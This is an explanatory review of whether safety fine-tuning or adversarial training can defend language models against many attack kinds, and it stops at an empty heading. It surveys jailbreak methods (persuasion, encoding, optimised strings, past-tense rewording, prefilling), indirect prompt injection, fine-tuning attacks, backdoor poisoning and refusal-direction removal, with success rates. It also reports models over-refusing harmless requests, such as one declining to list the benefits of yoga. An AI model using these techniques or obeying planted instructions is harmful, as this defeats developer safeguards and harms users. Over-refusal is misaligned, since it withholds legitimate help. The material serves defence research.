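# Can one training-based defence protect a language model against many kinds of attack?

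## Kinds of attack, safety fine-tuning, and what covering many attacks means

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies turn these models into chat assistants and train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and to follow the instructions of the business that deploys them. People have looked for ways around this training since the first assistants reached the public. Security researchers call these ways attacks, and they call anything a developer does in response a defence.

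Some defences filter a model's inputs or outputs. A training-based defence instead adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers disagree about whether one course of such training can protect a model against many kinds of attack at once, including kinds the developer had not seen before training. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "many kinds of attack".

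### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal, including harmful information, but does not reliably answer questions, let alone refuse them. All later training is called post-training. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

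Later developers adapted a training method from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and trained the base model GPT-3 in three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This was very little data compared with the pretraining text, yet people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3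 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The gain in safety was more modest, with about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked the model to be respectful.

Post-training today follows the same outline, but the parts vary. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three usual components: supervised fine-tuning (imitation of examples), direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation needs no reward model. It takes a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. For safety, the better answer is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports trying two ways of making such pairs. In one, a person wrote the refusal and the model's own earlier reply was the bad example. In the other, the developers instructed the model to refuse and used the refusal it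 produced. They chose the second method. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", so people no longer supply all of the judgements.

The supervised part has a simple formula, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) sets out as a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} l(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} l(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

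Here $x_h^i$ is a harmful request and $y_r^i$ the refusal that should follow it, while $x_b^j$ is a benign request and $y_a^j$ a proper answer. The loss $l$ is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability, and training lowers the total. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two kinds of example. A higher $\alpha$ makes the model refuse harmful requests more reliably but risks over-refusal, where it refuses harmless requests too. One variant puts a few words of agreement before the refusal in each training example, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has started to comply. The reinforcement-learning version rewards the model for the right behaviour and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

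That formula does not include an attacker. It sums over a finite list of requests, and the model's response to a harmful request unlike any on the list depends on how well the training generalises. Developers rarely rely on safety fine-tuning alone. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) mentions demonstrations of correct refusals, a reminder of the safety policy in every conversation, and filters on the input.

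### Who attacks, and what they can change

A threat model states what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what means they have. Without one, it is unclear what it means to call a model robust. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they control: the queries they send, the resources a model reads while it runs, some of the training data, or the model itself. What attackers know about the model varies separately from what they control. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a white-box attacker can inspect the weights, and gray-box attackers fall in between.

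To compare the kinds of attack, suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot to advise its customers, and the developer has trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack as submitting an altered version $P'$ of a prompt $P$ that the model would refuse, to try to get an on-topic answer to $P$. Their attacker has only the chat window and cannot see the model's weights or change the earlier messages or the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. The attacker can adjust the attack based on the model's replies.

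The most common jailbreaks work by persuasion. For example, a customer tells the bookshop assistant that she has already read the novel and only wants to check her memory, or asks it to play a gossiping librarian. In these requests, the model's training to be helpful and stay in character conflicts with its training to refuse. Other jailbreaks encode the same question, for example in Morse code or in a language that few people write online. If the model learned to read that form in pretraining but its safety examples never included it, the model may answer as though no rule applied.

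An attacker can also automate the wording. In the best-known method, GCG, a program adds a string of characters to the request and repeatedly changes the string to make a compliant reply more likely. At the bookshop, the question about the murderer would be followed by what looks like gibberish. GCG needs access to some model's weights, though NIST notes that strings found on an open model often work on closed ones. Other automated attacks produce readable text by having a second language model reword the request while a third judges the results. Finally, an attacker can spread the request over many turns, without asking for the ending in any single message. A customer might ask about the country house, then the guests, then whose alibi breaks down in chapter twenty.

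These families overlap, since an attacker can translate a role-play or optimise a persuasive story. In *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies last extended in May 2026, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore give each attack every label that fits. This overlap complicates training on "all kinds" of attack, because the kinds are categories that researchers use for convenience, and attackers can easily combine them in new ways.

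Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a model should follow, and it is indirect when a third party plants it in data the model reads. Suppose the bookshop assistant looks up readers' reviews before it recommends anything, and a publisher has added a line to one review telling any assistant to recommend the publisher's own titles. The customer never sees the line. It doesn't look harmful, so a model that has learned only to spot harmful requests has no reason to refuse. The model needs to consider who is giving the instruction, not just what it asks for. NIST traces the weakness to the fact that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that someone has typed into a form. The victim is often the user. The attack can do more harm when the model is an agent,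 a system that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, because the planted text can then lead to an action as well as a bad answer.

A weight-level attack changes the model itself. An attacker who can download the bookshop model, or pay for a service that trains it further, might train it on a small set of questions and answers that name the culprit. The model would then give away endings to anyone who asks. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long review of open problems, already treated it as established that a little further training can undo safety fine-tuning. In a poisoning attack, which happens earlier, the attacker plants documents in the developer's training data so that the finished model gives away endings whenever a question contains some odd phrase, and otherwise behaves well. Researchers call the hidden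 behaviour a backdoor and the phrase its trigger. Tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

Hong and colleagues advise against ranking all of these attacks on one scale from weak to strong. In their account, long conversations and changes to the weights are separate threats that arise in different kinds of deployment, and they are "not simply stronger versions of public-API prompting". A company that keeps its weights secret and sells no training service faces little risk from changes to the weights but considerable risk from long conversations.

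### Training against the worst allowed input

Adversarial training puts the attacker into the formula. Rather than a fixed list of requests, the developer trains on inputs that a search has turned up because they make the current model fail. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a training method of that name, gives the general statement:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{N}(x)} \mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}),\, y\big)\right]$$

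In the formula, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an original input, and $y$ is the response the developer wants. $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the threat model allows, and $\hat{x}$ is one of them. $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ measures how far the model's behaviour on $\hat{x}$ is from $y$. The inner maximum is the largest loss over all allowed versions of $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages these maximum losses over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum gives $\hat{\theta}$, the weights that make this average as small as possible.

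Suppose one harmful request has three allowed wordings, and the model's loss is 0.1 on the plain wording, 0.3 on the second and 2.5 on the third. Ordinary fine-tuning on the plain wording has almost nothing left to correct. Adversarial training searches for the wording with the highest loss, which is the third, and adjusts the weights to lower it. If that adjustment raises the loss on the second wording to 0.9, the next search will pick the second wording, and training continues to alternate between searching and adjusting. Language models need a more complex loss than this example suggests, because they can go wrong in endless ways and also have to stay useful.

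*MixAT* shows that the same formula describes quite different defences, depending on what the set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ contains. It can contain rephrasings of the request, which correspond to jailbreaks by persuasion. It can contain the request followed by any string of $k$ tokens, which corresponds to attacks with optimised strings. Or it can contain every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of the numbers that represent the request inside the model. This last kind of change is called a continuous perturbation, and it need not match any real text. Researchers use it because a computer can search a continuous space far faster than it can search through words.

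The formula requires good behaviour only on inputs in $\mathcal{N}(x)$. Even within that set, no one computes the true maximum, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ strings of length 20. The developer instead trains on the worst input that the search could find in the time available. Indirect injection fits the formula only if the developer also changes $y$, since the right response to a planted instruction is to carry on with the user's task rather than refuse it. Weight-level attacks do not fit, because the formula assumes that $\theta$ stays as the defender left it.

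### What a "universal" defence would cover

Researchers who call a defence universal or general may be making any of three claims, and showing that one is true is poor evidence for the others.

Covering many attacks may mean covering many techniques, from persuasion through encoding to optimised strings, while the attacker's aim and access stay fixed. *MixAT* tests a claim of this sort. Its main experiments put 40 harmful requests to each model in seven ways, once plainly and six times using a known attack. Most of the six are held-out attacks, meaning kinds that were not used in training. All six work through the text of the prompt.

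Defences also differ in which attacker goals they cover. NIST lists four: misuse of the model's abilities, corruption of its work, access to private information, and disruption of the service. A model that never helps with a crime may still reveal its confidential system prompt, or forward a customer's email because a web page contains an instruction to do so. Published figures usually concern a single goal. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This large gain came from new training techniques, and OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks in general, including over longer interactions. But the 91.5% figure covers only one sort of misuse and does not show how the model handles planted instructions.

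The most demanding claim is that the same training protects a model across levels of access, whether the attacker has a chat window, can plant text in a document, or has a copy of the weights and the means to train them. As the formula shows, adversarial training on inputs is not designed to do this. Any such protection would come from luck or from some deeper change in the model.

In the literature on attacks, a universal jailbreak is a single text that works on many different requests, so "universal" doesn't refer to how many kinds of attack a defence covers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* listed as an open question whether robustness against one type of jailbreak transfers to the others.

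### Success rates, one attack at a time and together

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack gets the forbidden behaviour. Lower is better for the defender. Take $n$ test cases, and let $Y_a(i)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on case $i$ and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_a(i)$$

Researchers define a successful attack differently, so their success rates differ. Wei and colleagues count an on-topic answer as a success and classify muddled replies as unclear. Hong and colleagues go further and treat a success rate as a property of the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge together, which may change when any of them does.

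Real attackers do not confine themselves to one method. The union success rate is the share of test cases broken by at least one attack in a set $A$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\cup} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a\in A} Y_a(i)$$

*MixAT* calls the union success rate ALO-ASR, for "at least one", and other papers call it best-of-all. It depends on the individual success rates and on how much the attacks overlap. If three attacks each succeed on 10 of 100 harmful requests, the union is 10% when they all break the same 10 requests and 30% when they break entirely different ones. If the attacks succeed independently, a request survives all three with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and the union is 27.1%. A table that listed only the three rates of 10% would look the same in every case, although the attacks together would break up to three times as many requests in one case as in another.

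Measured results show the same gap on a larger scale. *MixAT* reports figures for Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, after an earlier team had given it adversarial training with continuous perturbations. Seven ways of asking, including the plain request, had success rates between 2.5% and 42.5%, with an average of 20%. The union, meaning the share of requests on which at least one of the seven succeeded, was 70%, so the best single rate badly understated the model's exposure. On the test set of 40 requests, the best single attack succeeded on 17 and the seven together succeeded on 28. If the seven had been independent, the union would have been about 83%, so their successes overlapped somewhat.

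A union figure depends on which attacks it includes. Adding an attack can raise the figure but never lower it, so 15% over three attacks may be a weaker result than 20% over ten. The figure also doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model that refuses every request scores 0%.

There are four views of what a single course of training can achieve. Wei and colleagues hold that safety fine-tuning inherently leaves gaps, because pretraining gives a model abilities that the safety examples don't cover and because refusing competes with the other aims of training. *MixAT* and similar methods are based on the expectation that training on the worst inputs a search can find will also protect against attacks the search did not include. OpenAI proposes that its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can learn to apply stated policies to any request and so better resist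 attempts to get round them. The fourth view is that each kind of attack needs its own defence, with trained refusals as one layer among several. This matches how OpenAI and Anthropic describe the safeguards on their current models, which combine safety training with classifiers and monitoring.

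## The view that safety fine-tuning leaves gaps by its nature

Wei and colleagues argue that jailbreaks result from how developers train chat models, so more training of the same kind will not produce general protection. Other researchers offer evidence from ordinary rewording, the internal workings of models and a mathematical proof. Together, this evidence shows that the gaps were wide in models up to 2024 and that some remain in models of 2025 and 2026, but it is harder to tell whether the gaps are unavoidable.

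### Two causes in the training itself

The first cause is competing objectives. An attacker can make a model's training to refuse conflict with its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. Suppose a customer tells the bookshop assistant to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement and then asks who the murderer is. The instruction about the opening is harmless, so the model follows it. After that opening, a refusal would be a very unusual continuation.

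The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than the safety examples do, and an attacker can exploit this difference by asking a question in Morse code.

Wei and colleagues tested these explanations by building attacks from them. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of spring 2023, using 32 requests drawn from the two companies' own safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. Two comparisons changed only the suspected cause. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when the prompt asked it to begin with an agreeable opening, but only 6% when the prompt asked for a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when given rules that forbade common refusal phrases, and none when those rules were reversed. The best combination of techniques succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, and for each model, at least one attack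 worked on every request. On 317 new requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of their three best attacks succeeded 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not remove either cause. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards. Reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving far from its earlier version, so pretraining still influences the model during safety training, and a larger model trained the same way has the same conflict. Mismatched generalisation may even get worse with size. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model in the study, could not follow requests written in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and 91% of its replies were muddled. GPT-4 could read them, and it answered 34% of the harmful ones. Each new ability gives people another way to write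 a harmful request. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and suggest that developers may need to bring human values into pretraining.

Their evidence for the two causes is indirect, as they acknowledge, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the details of their training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third cause, a lack of robustness on the kinds of request that safety training does cover. The training includes too few examples of some kinds, so a small change to a familiar request may be enough to get past it.

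### Ordinary rewording

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tests plain English requests rather than encoded ones, and changes only their tense. A bookshop customer, for instance, would ask how readers used to explain the ending instead of asking who the murderer is. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each, and a request counted as broken if any version got a harmful answer.

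GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the reworded ones, or 65% according to a stricter judge model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%, or 25% according to the stricter judge. The 20 attempts explain only part of the rise, since a single past-tense version succeeded on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. A much more elaborate attack, using strings of characters optimised on another model, worked on only 1%. OpenAI had apparently defended GPT-4o against that known attack but not against the simpler one. The o1-preview model, which reasons before it answers, answered 78% of the requests, though its replies often contained less usable detail.

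Questions about the future worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety examples may include more hypothetical requests than historical ones, or that models treat history as harmless. They also note that refusal training carries over fairly well between languages. Its failure across tenses is therefore hard to predict from how different two prompts look to a person.

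*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested models with prompts meant not to look like attacks. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers produced about 1,000 plain paraphrases and about 1,000 natural questions on the same subject that a harmful answer would fit. GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests, but it gave a harmful answer to at least one paraphrase for 67% of them and to at least one related question for 89%.

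These rates apply to a very patient attacker. On average, only 36 of the 1,000 related questions worked on GPT-4o. The related questions also contained hints of the answer, which a real attacker may not have. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repetition alone can inflate a success rate. In one of their experiments, 100 tries at each unchanged request got a harmful answer for half of the requests. Repetition doesn't explain the result for GPT-4o, and the wording did matter, because 100 tries at the original wording succeeded for only 3% of requests.

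Nguyen and colleagues give a stronger reason to distrust some of the evidence for mismatched generalisation. Attacks in languages with little online text had a 96.0% success rate when the test only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a model judged whether the reply was harmful and useful. Much of the apparent gap in safety training was the model failing to give a useful answer. The studies of tense and of related questions are less prone to this problem because they used model judges and plain English.

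Newer models are still vulnerable to rewording, but to very different degrees. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes a small model trained to wrap harmful requests in stories. With one attempt at each of 200 requests, the stories succeeded 81% of the time against GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released for download in 2025, and 33% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-OSS was the attack's original target, which may explain some of the difference. The past-tense figures are for models from 2024. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) extends past-tense rewording to image generators and reports success rates of 67% on GPT-Image-2 and 83% on a Gemini image model. That attack also adds historical detail after each refusal and escalates after each success, so these rates don't show how well a change of tense alone would work on a current text model.

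### Attacks in combination

If safety training taught a model to recognise harm in general, attacks that fail separately should also fail together. The 2023 results from Wei and colleagues provide a test of this. On Claude v1.3, asking for an agreeable opening worked on none of the 32 requests, forbidding refusal phrases worked on 5, and encoding the request in Base64 worked on 12. The three attacks used separately therefore worked on at most 17 different requests, but combining them worked on 21. At least four of those requests had withstood each attack on its own.

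In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) looked for the same effect in a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI trained this smaller GPT-OSS model both to rank instructions by source and to reason about safety before answering. The full attack combined a comparison of good and bad answers presented as teaching material, an expert role for the model, and a demand that the model rate its own reply. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each of seven kinds of harm. They report a success rate of 14.3% for the comparison alone and 71.4% for all three elements together.

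This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The two rates count kinds of harm, one and five out of seven, so they do not show how many of the 70 prompts succeeded. The comparison and the self-rating together also reached five of seven, so the expert role added nothing to the rate. The breakdown gives no result for the self-rating alone, which may have produced most of the effect on its own. Shida and colleagues attribute their result to overloading the model's capacity to keep track of its rules, but they did not measure this. Their study agrees with the 2023 pattern and extends it to one small model from 2025.

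The argument depends more on the number of ways to combine attack techniques than on any one success rate. Twenty techniques form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination can be worded in many ways, so no list of safety examples will cover them all.

### What safety training changes inside a model

Generalisation may fail partly because safety training changes very little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, which have only been through pretraining. The base version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its reply with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%. A base model can already continue a refusal, so it only needs to learn how to begin one to look safe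 in an ordinary test.

The chat models had largely learned just that. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and measured, token by token, how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. They call this shallow safety alignment. If $h$ is a harmful answer to the request $x$ and $h_1$ is its first token, the probability of the answer is a product:

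$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model will almost never give the answer on its own, but if an attacker gets the first token into the reply by some other means, only the second factor matters. In prefilling, the attacker does this directly by writing the first words of the model's reply. With five tokens of a harmful answer in place, the chat version of Llama-2-7B went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens in 57.0%. Many optimised strings work less directly, by making the model more likely to open its reply agreeably.

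Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why nearly all of the learning in safety training goes into the opening of a refusal. The loss for a token to which the model gives probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and training pushes up that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95, but it is only 0.02 for a later word that already has a probability of 0.98 because the earlier words make it predictable. Their theorem assumes that later tokens are almost certain, whereas the probabilities they measured in two Llama models levelled off at around 0.5, so the theorem describes a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the weakness to token-by-token training, and argues that it arises under supervised fine-tuning,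 reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation alike.

Of the findings behind this view, the weakness to prefilling has been replicated most thoroughly on recent models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of the research group FAR.AI tested 50 open models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7. They used 179 requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, and 23 styles of prefilled opening with five versions of each. They counted an attack as successful only when two judge models agreed. For almost every model, at least one opening worked on nearly 100% of requests. The lowest success rate was 75%, against Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models generally resisted the attacks no better than smaller ones.

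Some of that exposure comes from the number of attempts, since DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests when the researchers simply repeated each one 115 times. But Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly refused under the same repetition, and a single style of opening still drew harmful answers to more than 90% of requests. The finding applies to models that people can download and run, because anyone running one can write the start of its reply. A company that serves its model over the internet can prevent users from doing this.

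A second line of research looks at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they averaged the activations for the two groups and subtracted one average from the other. The result $r$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $\hat{r}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. Removing it from an activation $x$ means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along it:

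$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

For example, removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from the activation $(3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Without this component, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but otherwise worked much as before. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

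Removing the direction requires access to the model's internals, so this result alone is little evidence of what a chat user can do. But Arditi and colleagues also found that optimised strings in the input suppress the same direction, which means an input can partly do what the researchers did by changing the internals.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, later computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear and impossible requests, and found that many pointed quite different ways. Strengthening any of them nevertheless had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals but left about 30% to 50% of the others. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a finding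 by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports extracting a refusal direction from a newer model, Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, and checking it by adding and removing it. Outsiders cannot run this test on the large closed models.

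### A theorem about hostile prompts

The most general argument is mathematical. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a probability distribution $P$ over text and give each sentence a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). They assume that the distribution is a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

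Here $P_{-}$ is a badly behaved component, $P_{+}$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem needs three conditions. The weight $\alpha$ must be greater than zero. The average score of $P_{-}$ must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text comes before. And the two components must remain distinguishable, in the sense that each further sentence drawn from $P_{-}$ favours $P_{-}$ over $P_{+}$ by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as a logarithm of the odds. Then for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and the theorem guarantees one with this many sentences:

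$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

In the proof, as a prompt adds sentences typical of $P_{-}$, it becomes more probable that the text comes from $P_{-}$, and the model continues accordingly. If $\alpha = e^{-20}$ (about two in a billion), $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a prompt length of $(20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5$, or just under five sentences. If better training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the length grows only to a little over six sentences.

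These values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. In their main experiment, about three sentences were enough to turn the chat version of Llama 2 13B from agreeable to disagreeable. Because no one can extract a model's true components, they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in place of $P_{-}$. They measured character traits and opinions, which differ considerably from refusing to help with a weapon.

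For models that refuse because of training but still hold the harmful knowledge, the theorem applies only if the mixture describes them accurately. This takes more than a nonzero chance of bad behaviour, because the equation requires $P(s) \geq \alpha P_{-}(s)$ for every text $s$, however long. Suppose training makes only the opening of a harmful text ten times less likely than it is under $P_{-}$. The whole text is then ten times less likely, and $\alpha = 0.1$ satisfies the requirement. If training instead makes every harmful sentence ten times less likely, a text of $n$ such sentences becomes $10^n$ times less likely, and no fixed $\alpha$ above zero works for all lengths. The theorem therefore applies most naturally to the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues found. It doesn't rule out training that suppresses harm throughout a text, though no one has shown that such training can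 work after every possible prompt.

The theorem also does not remove the practical limits on an attacker. The attacker needs text typical of the bad component, and a developer can cap the length of prompts, which Wolf and colleagues suggest as a possible guardrail. But they also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in its base model. They conjecture that if safety training makes bad behaviour rarer and also easier to single out, it may not lengthen the prompt an attacker needs at all. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) does not settle this, because it is about how well any method can do with a fixed base model and a fixed reward.

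### Training a model to recover

If the problem is that models learn only how to begin a refusal, developers can also teach them to refuse later in a reply. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which the reply starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Ordinary safety data lacks such examples because they are so unnatural that people would hardly ever write them. The researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on a mix of these examples, ordinary refusals and harmless conversations.

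| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised strings (GCG), first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised strings (GCG), second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model only slightly less helpful, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The protection it gave is good evidence that fine-tuning can work against attacks it was not trained on, because the training examples contained no optimised strings or unusual sampling. But protection was uneven, and optimised strings still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. The model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

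Lyu and colleagues found that depth alone does not solve the problem. When they inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal, models often continued the passage, even after many tokens of refusing. They propose training the model to recover at any point in the reply, using the inserted passages that do the most damage. Their first version reduced this weakness and held up reasonably well against several common jailbreaks.

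Other methods change the order of safety training or the point at which the model makes the safety decision. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, on three models, preference training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard method, and that most of the gain persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the conversation before it replies, so that the decision no longer depends on the first words of a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives some reason to think that such repairs can use information the model already has. As a harmful reply gets longer, the model's activations at certain marker tokens separate harmful from harmless text more clearly, but standard training has not connected this information to stopping the reply.

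### Narrow data or a flawed method

The remaining reply is that the gaps come from narrow training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with their own attack, which rewrites harmful requests as questions about the past. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense questions derived from 50 harmful requests, then attacked it with 50 other requests. When refusals made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, so the model had learned to refuse past-tense questions about subjects that were not in its new examples. But over-refusal on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. With refusals at 2% of the data, over-refusal was only 6%, but 24% of the attacks still worked.

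So a developer who knows about a gap can close it, with a drawback that more careful data might reduce. The experiment does not show whether learning about the past tense helps with any other kind of rewording. An older case suggests it may not. Claude v1.3 withstood every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, which they took as a sign that Anthropic had trained it against role-play. It refused even a harmless request framed as role-play, but other kinds of attack still worked on it.

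Newer models are similarly uneven in how well they resist different attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, using attacks developed on open models. Optimised strings from GCG, which succeeded on every request to the 2023 model Vicuna, succeeded on 2% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another attack in the same comparison succeeded on 44% of requests when it could use all its attempts, and on about 12% of individual attempts. The improvement over older models is large, but the figures cannot separate the effect of training from that of any filters around the model.

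Both sides can accept these results, but they disagree about what will happen as developers close more gaps. If the only problem is narrow training data, then training on a wider range of natural prompts, as Addepalli and colleagues recommend, should also make attacks left out of training less successful. If the method is at fault, each repair will work only against the attacks it targets, while new abilities and new combinations open further gaps. Wei and colleagues' argument from scale does not settle the question for mismatched generalisation, because it concerns larger models whose safety training stays as narrow as before. Their case is stronger for competing objectives, because adding examples does not change a training objective that rewards a model both for going along with the user and for refusing.

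## The view that training on worst-case inputs gives general protection

Researchers who favour adversarial training agree with Wei and colleagues that no list of safety examples can include every wording of a harmful request, so they train the model against the worst disturbance a search can find. A model that behaves well under the worst disturbance in a large set also behaves well under all the others, so it should matter little which trick an attacker uses.

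Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue for this view most directly in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They want to protect a model from failures that its developer has not found, without examples of the inputs that cause them. A model can receive an enormous variety of inputs, but it processes them through a much smaller and more orderly set of internal concepts. If a role-play and a string of gibberish both get the bookshop assistant to name the murderer, they may do so by putting it into a similar internal state, even though the two texts look nothing alike. Searching for dangerous internal states might therefore find problems that searching through texts would miss.

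The argument covers only disturbances in the set, so a method's protection depends heavily on what it disturbs. It may disturb the text itself, the numbers that represent the text, or the activations deeper inside the model.

### Searching for hostile strings during training

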